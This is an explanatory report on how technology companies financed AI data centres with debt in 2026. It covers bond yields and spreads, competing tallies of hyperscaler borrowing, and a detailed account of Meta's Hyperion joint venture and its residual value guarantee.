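# AI companies' borrowing and bond investors' worry over hidden liabilities, August 2026

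## What happened in August 2026 and what the terms mean

Technology companies spent heavily on artificial intelligence in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, and they paid for more of it with debt than before. The largest borrowers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud and data-centre businesses: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They borrow mainly by selling bonds to insurers, pension funds and investment funds. Separate companies that own the buildings or the chips do some of the borrowing, and a larger, richer company promises to cover part of any loss to their lenders.

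Bond investors were nervous by late July, when Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that the price of insurance against an Oracle default had risen. Four pieces of news followed in August.

- 10 August: the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for customers who want its hardware. The agreements were preliminary, as NVIDIA (2026) noted at the end of its press release.
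- 15 August: Bloomberg reported that bond investors were uneasy about roughly $70 billion of guarantees that do not appear as debt on the guarantors' balance sheets. The story was in circulation abroad by the next day, for instance in Al Bayan's *70 ملياراً من «الديون الخفية» تقلق مستثمري سندات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).
- 21 August: Prior (2026), in *AI Debt Surge Threatens To Crowd Out Stock Market*, reported a Bank of America tally of $309 billion in investment-grade AI debt so far that year.
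- 27 August: news services carried an interview on Bloomberg TV with Matthias Reschke, who runs investment-grade finance in Europe for the bank JPMorgan. He said that banks would keep testing the price at which investors would take part in these deals.

The worry about guarantees predated Nvidia's announcement of its plan, according to *AI债务狂潮背后*, 龙's account of the Bloomberg story for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article's term for the concern translates as "phantom liabilities". The plan suggested that many more such guarantees would soon follow, because Nvidia offered to support part of the value of some projects itself.

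### What the three figures measure

Investors lent companies the $309 billion between January and August, and the companies have to repay it with interest whether or not AI turns out to be profitable. The figure covers only debt sold in those months, so it leaves out whatever the same companies still owed from earlier years.

The $70 billion is the total of guarantees attached to three deals, two of them Meta's and one the chip designer Broadcom's. Nobody has lent or borrowed it in that sense. The guarantors have to pay only if a customer stops paying or walks away and the assets then prove to be worth too little.

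According to Prime's *Долговой бум ИИ проверяет инвесторов на терпимость* (2026), the credit spread on hyperscalers' bonds was about 55 basis points, or 0.55 of a percentage point, wider than on other companies' debt in the United States. Reschke's figure measures price rather than the volume of borrowing, so the gap could widen in a month with no bond sales or stay the same when companies sell many bonds.

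Adding the three figures together, or using one to check another, therefore makes no sense. Nvidia's $500 billion differs from all three because it is a target. Nvidia described it as the total that its partners' financing platforms are meant to raise over time, and said it is neither Nvidia's revenue nor a single fund.

The figures also relate to two separate worries that press coverage tended to combine. The first is about the amount of debt. In an August Reuters report carried by CTV News, Neil Sutherland of the fund manager Schroders said of the rising yields, "It's not really a credit issue with higher-quality technology companies". He thought Amazon and Google would repay, and that investors wanted a premium because there was so much debt to absorb. The second worry is about obligations that are hard to see and value. Brian Gelfand, who helps run global credit at the investment firm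 TCW, was referring to these when he told Bloomberg that the risk of a rare, severe loss was on the high side, given that the promises sit off the balance sheet.

### A bond, its yield and its spread

A company's bond might have a face value of $1,000, a coupon of 5% and ten years to run. The face value is what the company repays at the end. The coupon is the fixed interest it pays each year until then, here $50. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price they paid, counting both the coupons and the final repayment. Someone who buys this bond for $1,000 earns a yield of 5%.

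Now suppose investors decide that they want 6% to lend to this company. On its next bond the company will have to offer a coupon of $60. The old bond still pays $50, and nobody can change that, so the only thing left to adjust is its price. The arithmetic is easiest when one year remains. The holder is about to receive $1,050 (the last coupon plus the face value), and a buyer who insists on 6% will pay $1,050 ÷ 1.06, which is about $991. With ten years remaining, the buyer discounts every payment in the same way, for as many years as it is away:

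price = 50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 50/1.06⁹ + 1,050/1.06¹⁰ ≈ $926

A buyer who pays $926 collects $50 a year and gains $74 when the bond matures, for a total return of 6% a year. This is what people mean when they say that bond prices fall as yields rise.

Traders measure small changes in yield in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 5% to 6% is 100 basis points. A rise of 55 basis points would take the ten-year bond from $1,000 to about $959. A thirty-year bond with the same coupon would fall to about $921, a loss of nearly 8%, because the holder is stuck with the old coupon for 20 more years. This is relevant to AI debt. George Catrambone of the asset manager DWS told Reuters that companies that used to issue mostly shorter-term debt were now selling more long-term bonds.

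Yields also move for reasons unrelated to the borrower, such as inflation or government borrowing. To exclude those effects, investors look at the spread, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity. If ten-year US Treasuries yield 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is 100 basis points. The spread compensates investors for the risk that the company defaults, the difficulty of selling the bond quickly, and holding more of one company's debt than they would otherwise want. Nobody can tell from the spread alone how much of it compensates for each.

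Reschke's 55 basis points measure the hyperscalers' spread relative to that of other corporate borrowers. Analysts told Reuters that Amazon recently sold $25 billion of long-dated bonds at roughly 120 basis points over Treasuries, about twice the spread it would have paid a year earlier. The extra 60 basis points add $150 million a year in interest on $25 billion, which Amazon can easily afford. The wider spread hurts existing holders of long Amazon bonds more, because it cuts the value of their bonds immediately but raises the company's interest costs only when it borrows again.

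Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P Global grade borrowers and individual bonds by the likelihood of repayment. A grade of BBB- or better (Baa3 at Moody's) counts as investment grade, which many insurers and pension funds require. A portfolio manager at the Canadian bank RBC told Quartz that domestic pension funds and insurers take up roughly 30% of US investment-grade debt, and that a similar share goes overseas. Pension funds and insurers tend to have payments to make decades from now, so a thirty-year bond from a solid company suits them. Borrowers whose debt is rated below investment grade have to find other buyers, who usually want a higher yield. Much of the structure behind AI financing exists to get debt an investment-grade rating when the company using the chips or the building could not get one alone.

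### Separate companies, leases and guarantees

A special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company set up only to own particular assets and borrow against them. If it fails to repay, its lenders have a claim on its assets and contracts, but they can claim from the companies behind it only what those companies have promised in writing.

The BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks) describes the usual arrangement for a data centre. Investors put some money into a separate vehicle as its owners, and the vehicle borrows the rest by selling debt privately. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or a commitment to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The vehicle uses the hyperscaler's rent to pay the interest. The hyperscaler spreads its expense over many years instead of paying a huge sum at the start, and most of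 the debt stays off its own books. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

Meta's data centre in rural Louisiana is the best-known case. Advisor Perspectives (2025) explained that a vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed the $27 billion. Its bonds carry a coupon of 6.6%, about 100 basis points more than Meta's own bonds paid, so the arrangement cost more than if Meta had borrowed the money itself.

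Such a deal relies on two kinds of promise, leases and guarantees. A lease is a contract to pay rent for the use of something over a set period. Once the building is ready, the tenant must pay the rent unconditionally as it falls due. A guarantee is a promise to pay if somebody or something else falls short. The most important kind here is the residual value guarantee, in which a company promises the lenders or owners that an asset will be worth at least an agreed amount and pays the difference if it isn't.

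龙 sets out the order of events in a chip deal, illustrated here with invented numbers. A vehicle borrows $100 million and buys chips. An AI company signs a five-year contract to use them, and its payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. After three years, the AI company stops paying while the vehicle still owes $45 million. The vehicle then rents the chips to someone else or sells them. If they bring in $50 million, the lenders are repaid and the guarantor pays nothing. If they bring in $30 million, the guarantor pays the missing $15 million, up to the contract's limit. In chip deals, the guarantor may well be the firm that designed or sold the chips.

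A company that has sold $15 million of bonds owes that amount whatever happens. That guarantor owes nothing today and will probably never owe anything, but it could owe up to $15 million if things go badly. Accountants call the guarantor's obligation a contingent liability because it depends on an event that may never happen. If the guarantor has a one-in-fifty chance of paying the full amount and otherwise pays nothing, its average cost is $300,000, though it will actually pay either nothing or $15 million.

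This is hard to record on a balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes on a given day, because each line has to hold a single number. The general rule in the United States, as 龙 summarises it, is that a company records a contingent liability once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Until then, it describes the promise in the notes to its accounts. Meta has written in its filings that a payment under its guarantee is not probable and that it has therefore recorded no liability. "Off balance sheet" here means only that the company has not recorded the promise as a liability. The word "hidden", popular in headlines, goes too far, because these practices are legitimate and companies often disclose the obligations in the notes, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Investors disagree about how likely the bad outcome is, which the notes can't settle.

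Leases cause a separate confusion. A company that signs a lease on a data centre still under construction records no lease liability until the building is available for use. The liability then goes on the balance sheet more or less on schedule, in good times or bad, whereas a company has to pay on a guarantee only if something goes wrong. Some of the totals for "hidden" debt that circulated in the summer of 2026 are much larger than Bloomberg's $70 billion, partly because they consist largely of leases like these.

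### Why profitable companies borrow

Companies this profitable used to have little need of the bond market, but their spending has grown. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) put the five hyperscalers' expected spending at roughly $800 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Technology companies turned to the bond market because they were finding it hard to cover infrastructure costs from their own funds alone, as 정 (2026) reported in October in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers could raise $400 billion from corporate bonds in 2026, about half of that year's expected spending.

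A company has to raise whatever its own funds don't cover from outside. It can sell new shares, but each existing share then becomes a claim on a smaller part of the profits. If it issues 10% more shares, someone who owned 1% of the company now owns about 0.91%. Bondholders are owed only interest and the return of their money, so shareholders who expect AI to be very profitable would rather borrow. But the company still owes the debt if the profits don't come. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, observed in December 2025 that the technology companies were adding to their debt, not just replacing old bonds with new ones, as Fortune (2025) reported.

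Those reasons apply to companies that could borrow cheaply in their own names, but many buyers of AI chips can't. AI laboratories and the smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds want computing power on a similar scale but don't have decades of profits to show a lender. Nvidia gave their uneven access to capital as the reason for its financing plan. These buyers may get a loan only if a stronger company guarantees it.

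## How much AI companies borrowed in 2026

Companies raised $456 billion for AI from public markets in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Bank of America. Investment-grade debt made up $309 billion of that, or 68%, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025. Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem* (2026) reported the figures on 20 August and attributed much of the debt to the five hyperscalers and billions more to Nvidia.

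### What Bank of America counted

Dow Jones gave no cut-off date for the $309 billion tally, and a few days could make a large difference. Alphabet alone raised $29 billion in August, equal to almost a tenth of the tally. The Alphabet figure comes from Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in 5paisa's *AI Boom Fuels Borrowing Surge as Tech Giants Raise $223 Billion* (2026).

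Dow Jones didn't break down the remaining $147 billion either. Most of it was probably new shares. ION Analytics (2026) put the rocket company SpaceX's planned stock market listing at $75 billion and a capital raise by Alphabet at $85 billion. Those two deals total $160 billion, more than the whole remainder, so Bank of America can't have counted both in full. It may have treated only part of SpaceX as an AI business, or Alphabet may not have raised all of its money by August.

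The 2025 figure helps clarify what the bank means by AI debt. In November 2025 its analyst Yuri Seliger counted $121 billion of debt from the five hyperscalers, including $27 billion for Meta's Louisiana data centre (Fortune, 2025). Amazon sold another $15 billion on the date of his note, which would bring the total to $136 billion. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' own bonds at $109 billion for 2025, and adding Meta's $27 billion gives the same total. The bank's tally therefore probably includes large investment-grade deals by separate data-centre companies, though the matching totals don't prove it.

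Public and private debt are hard to separate, because one bank can count as a bond what another counts as a private loan. Eufinger and Sakasai, who write for the business school IESE, class the Louisiana deal as private credit. However, BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* notes that the privately sold debt of such vehicles sometimes has investment-grade features.

A public-market tally leaves out ordinary private credit, where a fund negotiates a loan directly with the borrower. It also leaves out shares that unlisted companies sell privately. Generative-AI companies raised $217.7 billion from such sales in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *GenAI companies eye public markets after record private fundraises* (2026). The tally also excludes the cash that companies earn and spend themselves, which is still the hyperscalers'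 largest source of money.

### Why other counts differ

Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion of AI-related debt issued that year by July 2026, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025, Axios reported. The total included loans and bonds from borrowers around the world. In a podcast from Goldman Sachs (2026), the bank's head of credit strategy research, Amanda Lynam, attributed $194 billion of the total to hyperscalers. The rest came from the wider AI industry, including data-centre projects and companies rated below investment grade.

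Counts of the hyperscalers' own bonds agree closely when adjusted to the same scope, though the exact matches are surely partly luck. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* (2026) gives $219 billion for hyperscalers and SpaceX in the first half of the year, in all currencies. Subtracting SpaceX's $25 billion leaves $194 billion, the same as Goldman's figure. Adding Alphabet's $29 billion in August brings the total to $223 billion, the same as Jefferies' figure in early September.

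The fund manager Vanguard counted a much smaller total, $132 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers up to 31 July, according to data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Vanguard compared this total with the supply of U.S. investment-grade bonds and seems to have left out bonds in foreign currencies. BNY's dollar-only figure was $162 billion, or $137 billion without SpaceX.

JPMorgan's figure of $576 billion covers all the bonds that 31 AI and data-centre borrowers had outstanding in early August, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). It includes bonds issued in earlier years, so it doesn't show how much those companies borrowed in 2026 alone.

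| Who counted | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | $132 billion | January to July | Five hyperscalers' bonds, apparently in dollars only |
| Goldman Sachs | $194 billion | January to mid-2026 | Hyperscalers' own debt worldwide |
| Jefferies | $223 billion | January to early September | Hyperscalers' bonds |
| S&P Global | $302 billion | January to 22 July | Five hyperscalers' debt and new shares |
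| Bank of America | $309 billion | January to August | Investment-grade AI debt, including other borrowers |
| Goldman Sachs | $489 billion | January to July | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide |
| JPMorgan | $576 billion | Outstanding in early August | Bonds of 31 AI and data-centre borrowers |

Bank of America's figure of $309 billion looks reasonable. Adding $25 billion each from Nvidia and SpaceX to Jefferies' $223 billion gives $273 billion, which leaves about $36 billion for data-centre vehicles and smaller borrowers.

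### Who sold the bonds

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), published at the end of November, lists about $229 billion of borrowing by four hyperscalers and none by Microsoft. Matt Brill runs investment-grade credit for North America at the fund manager Invesco, whose funds may hold some of the bonds. The table adds Nvidia and SpaceX. *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026) reports that each sold $25 billion of bonds in June.

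| Borrower | In dollars | In other currencies | Large sales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | About $36 billion | In the summer |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | About $35 billion | About $32 billion in February; $29 billion in August |
| Meta | $25 billion | None listed | In the first half of the year |
| Oracle | $25 billion | None listed | February |
| Nvidia | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion in June |
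| SpaceX | $25 billion | None listed | $25 billion in June |
| Microsoft | None | None | None |

Alphabet's February figure, from Cresset's *Market Update 2/24/26* (2026), combines sales in several markets. Eufinger and Sakasai put Oracle's February total at $30 billion, which is too high for bonds alone if Brill's $25 billion covers all its bonds for the year. Oracle may have sold other securities alongside the bonds.

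BNY counted seven bond sales of $25 billion or more in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous seven years combined. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that there had been nine in the United States by late October, all but one of them by technology companies. The exception was Skydance, which was paying for an acquisition.

Hyperscalers sold $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024, or 2% of U.S. investment-grade supply, according to Vanguard's data. Their share rose to 11% in the first seven months of 2026. Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman, put the share for all AI-related borrowers at about 18%. Eufinger and Sakasai cite an estimate of roughly 30%, but that is a share of net supply, which is new bonds minus those repaid. Much of the market's borrowing only replaces maturing debt, so borrowers that are adding debt make up a larger share of net supply.

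### Longer maturities and foreign currencies

AI borrowers sold an even larger share of long-term debt, 40% of the investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more in 2026, Ablon said. He said Amazon rose from 20th to first within a year in the main index of these bonds when ranked by duration, a measure of how sensitive bond prices are to changes in yields. Alphabet rose from 86th to 18th. An index fund that holds the whole market now takes on much more of both companies' long-term risk, regardless of its manager's view of AI.

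Long bonds suit the borrowers because the companies don't have to refinance while they are still finding customers for their data centres. Insurers and pension funds had also wanted more long bonds than were available. Ablon remembered clients waiting for someone to issue 30-year debt, and Brill wrote that long bonds were still relatively scarce at the start of 2026. Heavy borrowing by technology companies, and by companies paying for mergers, ended the shortage. By summer, investors were more willing to accept shorter bonds than long ones.

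Alphabet went furthest. In February it became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. The final repayment on such a bond hardly matters to the price. If investors want a yield of 6%, a promise of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $174 today and the same promise in 100 years is worth about $3:

1,000/1.06³⁰ ≈ 174 and 1,000/1.06¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3

Nearly all of the value is in the interest payments, so the buyer is betting that Alphabet will keep paying interest for several decades.

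Amazon and Alphabet also borrowed abroad. About $71 billion of the four hyperscalers' bonds, or 31%, were in foreign currencies, according to Brill. Lynam named Canadian dollars, sterling, Australian dollars and yen. She thought Europe had supplied surprisingly little and was an obvious place to raise more. She reasoned that hyperscalers could borrow far more than U.S. bond investors could easily absorb and still keep their investment-grade ratings, so other markets would have to take some of the debt.

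### The gap between spending and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after running costs, interest and tax. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $416 billion in 2025, and by the end of July analysts expected $777 billion for 2026, according to Vanguard's data. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported that Goldman analysts, using a similar figure of $770 billion, found that capital expenditure equalled 100% of the companies' operating cash flow. On these figures, the five as a group would have no free cash flow in 2026.

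The average conceals large differences. Eufinger and Sakasai compared the forecasts for each company in May:

- Oracle's capital expenditure would be about twice its operating cash flow.
- Amazon's would also exceed its cash flow, by less.
- Alphabet and Meta would have a little cash left over.
- Microsoft would have plenty.

Oracle can't use Microsoft's spare cash, so it has to raise money even if the five companies break even as a group. That spare cash also explains why Microsoft could stay out of the bond market. But the size of a company's shortfall doesn't reliably show how much it borrowed. Alphabet sold about $80 billion of bonds and Oracle $25 billion, although in May analysts still expected Alphabet to cover its spending.

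One reason is that forecasts changed quickly. In July Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. Companies also need cash for dividends, share buybacks and maturing bonds, none of which count as capital expenditure. Lynam also said the hyperscalers were borrowing ahead of several years of investment. A company that expects to need $50 billion next year may prefer to sell bonds now, while buyers are willing.

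Debt has grown faster than the 2026 cash shortfall alone would require. Goldman estimated that the hyperscalers financed 27% of their capital expenditure with debt in 2025 and would finance about a third in 2026. A third of $770 billion in capital expenditure is a little over $250 billion.

Brill was fairly relaxed about this. He wrote that the hyperscalers' debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) had grown by $323 billion. That growth improved their ability to pay interest. But EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes depreciation, the charge that deducts the cost of those chips from profit over time.

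He expected the group's free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. This forecast depends on spending growing more slowly and on EBITDA growing by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. Analysts expected spending to level off at between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, but they have underestimated it before. At the start of 2025, they expected hyperscalers to spend $296 billion in 2026, well under half of the later forecasts.

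### From August to December

Sales of U.S. investment-grade bonds passed their annual record on 26 October, when the total for 2026 reached $1.76 trillion. The old record was $1.75 trillion, from 2020, and companies sold $1.59 trillion in 2025, according to the Bloomberg data that 정 cites. The date depends on whose figures are used. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) cites SIFMA, the U.S. securities industry's trade group, which puts the 2020 record at $1.85 trillion.

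Hyperscalers and SpaceX accounted for around half of the growth in bond sales in the first half of 2026. Total sales rose 30%, or roughly $280 billion, from a year earlier. Hyperscalers and SpaceX sold $162 billion of dollar bonds in those six months, whereas hyperscalers had sold no more than about $20 billion in the first eight months of 2025. BNY found that hyperscalers and SpaceX sold 13% of all the bonds in the first half of 2026, while banks sold 31%.

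Hyperscalers seem to have borrowed much less in the autumn. Jefferies had counted $223 billion by early September, and Brill's figures total $229 billion almost three months later. The two may have converted currencies differently or included slightly different deals, so the true increase could be larger than $6 billion, but it would still be small compared with Alphabet's bond sales in August alone.

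JPMorgan's forecasts from early August can be checked against Brill's numbers, at least in part. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) gives the details:

- $540 billion of bonds from technology, media and telecom companies in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of $450 billion.
- $317 billion of that from hyperscalers, including about $85 billion to finance data-centre projects.
- $146 billion from other technology companies, almost double the previous $78 billion, mainly because of Nvidia's sale in June.

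Without the data-centre projects, JPMorgan's hyperscaler forecast is $232 billion. Brill's figure, with a month of the year left, is very close at $229 billion. If JPMorgan meant only dollar bonds, however, the comparable figure is $158 billion and the forecast was much too high. Forecasts of about $250 billion from Goldman and $247 billion from the research firm CreditSights were also close if bonds in all currencies are counted.

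JPMorgan expected Meta to return to the bond market after its third-quarter results, and called Microsoft the biggest unknown because it had not sold bonds since 2017. Microsoft still had not sold any by late November. Meta's total for the year was $25 billion, so it probably did not make a second large sale.

The bank's older forecast for the whole market was more accurate than most. The bank had predicted that companies would sell $1.81 trillion of U.S. investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to Oninvest's *AI boom will lead to record bond offering in 2026*. By 26 October, sales were $50 billion short of that total. Companies had been selling nearly $140 billion a month since the end of June, and at that pace they would have passed the forecast in early November.

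Estimates of how much more the hyperscalers could borrow varied widely. JPMorgan thought they could add around $1.7 trillion of investment-grade debt before investors worried much about holding too much of it. Goldman calculated that they could add about $2 trillion if credit ratings were the only limit, but only $510 billion in the U.S. market before they matched the big U.S. banks, the largest borrowers in the bond index. At $250 billion a year, the hyperscalers would reach the $510 billion limit in about two years and JPMorgan's in nearly seven. Some of Goldman's clients thought even $510 billion was too high, since they already owned a lot of technology shares.

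Goldman expected borrowing to peak in 2027, with debt covering 35% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. If they spent the $1.08 trillion analysts forecast for that year, they would borrow almost $380 billion in their own names. Lynam expected separate companies to borrow a further $300 billion through data-centre and other project deals.

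## How Meta financed data centres outside its balance sheet

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved it into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. They agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, according to a press release from Meta (2025). That sum pays for the buildings and for power, cooling and network connections, but not for the chips, which Meta presumably buys itself.

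### From the bondholders to the builders

Blue Owl raised most of its share through the SPV Beignet Investor. According to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a compilation of public documents and press reports, Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds on 16 October 2025. The bonds have a coupon of 6.581%, a spread of 225 basis points over Treasuries and a final maturity of 30 May 2049. They amortise, meaning that Beignet repays the principal in instalments rather than all at the end.

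Only large institutions could buy the bonds, and few did. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion worth. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion. That left about $6 billion for all other investors.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below its rating for Meta, and its analysts explained the decision in a webinar, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). They considered the project fairly risky by itself but thought Meta's backing lowered the risk, according to The Information.

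The money then moved as follows.

1. Meta put land and partly finished buildings into the venture.
2. Beignet raised nearly $30 billion. Besides the bonds, this included about $2.5 billion from Blue Owl's funds, a figure given by the financial news service AllMind.
3. Blue Owl's side paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture, and the venture passed about $3 billion of it to Meta.
4. The two owners cover the remaining costs, 80% and 20%, while the venture pays the contractors. Meta manages the construction.

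Meta was supposed to be investing in the venture, but it received $3 billion, probably because it had already built more than its 20% share. If Blue Owl's $7 billion bought 80% of the venture, the other 20% was worth $1.75 billion. Meta would then have contributed assets worth about $4.75 billion and taken $3 billion back. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to this estimate. This explanation is simpler than that of MTS, which took the payment to mean that Meta had recovered everything it had spent and started the project with spare cash.

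Beignet also raised more than Blue Owl's share of the building costs. That share was about $23 billion, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*, so nearly $7 billion was left over. Meta doesn't start paying rent until the middle of 2029, and interest on the bonds up to then comes to about $6.5 billion:

$27.3 billion × 6.581% × 3.6 years ≈ $6.5 billion

The surplus most likely pays that interest, so for the first three and a half years bondholders are mostly getting back money they lent.

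Blue Owl's own $2.5 billion is only about 8% of what Beignet raised. If the campus were Beignet's only means of repayment, a fairly small fall in the campus's value would cause losses for bondholders.

### Meta's rent and its right to leave

From 2029, Meta will pay rent to the venture. Beignet will use its share to pay interest and repay principal, and Blue Owl's funds will keep the rest. Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year.

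The leases start on 1 June 2029, according to *Study*, an analysis of the deal by the investor findvalue23. Meta must pay the full rent from then even if the buildings are late, although it gets credits that it recovers gradually. It also pays any construction costs above 105% of the budget. Meta therefore bears most of the risk of delays and overspending, which usually worry lenders to a building project.

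Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it four times, for a total of 20 years. It can therefore leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. Leases for data centres of this kind normally run for at least ten years, as Bisnow noted. The shorter term also helps to keep the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

Even if Beignet received all $12.31 billion in rent and spent it all on the bonds, it would still owe more than $21 billion in 2033. The bondholders therefore need Meta either to stay or to compensate them if it leaves.

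In a motion asking for an investigation of the deal, the environmental law group Earthjustice drew on Wall Street Journal reporting to describe what would follow an exit. Beignet would sell the campus and repay the bondholders first, then Blue Owl's funds. If the sale didn't raise enough to cover the bondholders' debt and Blue Owl's investment plus a profit, Meta would pay the difference.

The motion also asked for a review of Entergy, the local electricity company. Entergy's contract to supply Hyperion is with Laidley, which owns the campus and now belongs to the venture. Meta's guarantee is to the venture, so a payment under it would help Entergy only indirectly, if at all.

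### How the guarantee works

Meta calls its promise a residual value guarantee. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it in that time, and certain other conditions are met, it compares the property's fair value with a guaranteed value. Fair value is an estimate of what a buyer would pay at that date. Meta pays the shortfall, if there is one, up to a cap:

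payment = max(0, min(C, G − V))

G is the guaranteed value, V is the fair value and C is the cap. The minimum stops the payment from exceeding the cap. The maximum stops it from going below zero, so the venture doesn't owe Meta money if a building is worth more than the guaranteed value.

Here is an invented example. Meta has guaranteed $20 billion, the cap is also $20 billion, and Meta leaves.

| Fair value of the building | Shortfall | Meta pays |
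|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | None | Nothing |
| $20 billion | None | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Nothing | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Suppose Beignet still owes its bondholders $19 billion when the building is worth $12 billion. The sale brings in $12 billion and Meta adds $8 billion under its guarantee. The bondholders get their $19 billion and the owners share the remaining $1 billion. The bondholders would have lost $7 billion without the guarantee, or $1 billion if it had been capped at $6 billion.

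The guaranteed values of Hyperion's properties initially total about $28 billion. According to Meta's filing, the most Meta would have to pay for each property is the shortfall below its guaranteed value, so it would pay the full guaranteed value only if the property were worth nothing.

The guaranteed value falls over time, but Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that it stays above the remaining debt on every date when it might be tested, according to MTS. If he is right, a payment from Meta plus the value of the campus would always be enough to repay the bonds in full. However, the formula uses an estimate of the campus's value, so the money could still fall short if the campus sold for much less.

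The guarantee is also more generous than its total suggests because Meta compares values property by property. MTS reports eleven leases, one for each building. If two buildings were guaranteed at $10 billion each and were worth $15 billion and $5 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $5 billion on the second, even though their combined value equalled the guaranteed $20 billion.

Bondholders should be protected until the bonds mature, even though the guarantee lasts 16 years from the start of the leases and the bonds last about 20. If Meta renews the leases for the last time in 2045, it has to pay rent until the end of May 2049, when the bonds mature. If it doesn't renew then, the guarantee should apply.

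Under this arrangement, buying the bonds is close to lending to Meta. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the Hyperion financing, places it among deals in which the bond's rating follows the tenant's credit. The bondholders' main risk is that Meta can't or won't pay.

At the end of March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. This consisted of the $28 billion guarantee, the $12.31 billion of rent, its $2.37 billion stake and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion it had yet to contribute. Meta is very unlikely to lose the full amount, because the guaranteed value will have fallen by 2033, when the first leases run out. The rent, which makes up much of the rest, is ordinary spending that gives Meta four years' use of a data centre. The $45.99 billion excludes rent for any later terms, which Meta owes only if it renews.

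### What Meta paid and what it gained

Beignet's coupon was 6.58% when Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%, according to findvalue23. The gap of 1.14 percentage points comes to about $310 million in the first year, which Meta pays through its rent.

findvalue23 put the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years, by multiplying one percentage point by $27 billion for every year. That is too high, because the debt shrinks as Beignet repays it. If Beignet pays only interest until mid-2029 and then equal annual amounts for 20 years, one percentage point costs about $4.4 billion. The actual repayment schedule may differ.

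Meta's rent also has to give Blue Owl a return. Funds like Blue Owl's aim for 10% to 12% a year, according to MTS. On $2.5 billion, that would be another $250 million to $300 million a year, so the difference in bond yields could account for only a little over half of the extra cost. MTS also cites a claim by Cembalest that Meta guaranteed Blue Owl a minimum return, but Meta's announcement and its note on the venture mention only the value guarantee.

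The coupon was probably high partly because a record amount of an unfamiliar bond was being sold in one go. Within about a week, the bonds had risen from face value to above 110 cents on the dollar, according to CRE Daily's *AI Infrastructure Drives $2B Pimco Profit In Meta Debt Deal*. Pimco had a paper gain of about $2 billion. On the repayment schedule assumed above, a price of 110 means a yield of about 5.6%, close to the yield on Meta's own bonds. Meta's side seems to have offered a considerably higher yield than investors would have accepted once they knew the deal.

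Meta could easily afford the cost, since it made $22.9 billion of operating profit in the first quarter of 2026. Part of the benefit was that Meta appeared to have less debt. Its long-term debt was $58.7 billion at the end of March, and borrowing Beignet's $27.3 billion directly would have increased that by nearly half.

Meta emphasises the partnerships' flexibility. On its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company was confident it could use the computing capacity arriving in 2026 and 2027 but was less sure what it would need from 2028. The partnerships let it reconsider every four years.

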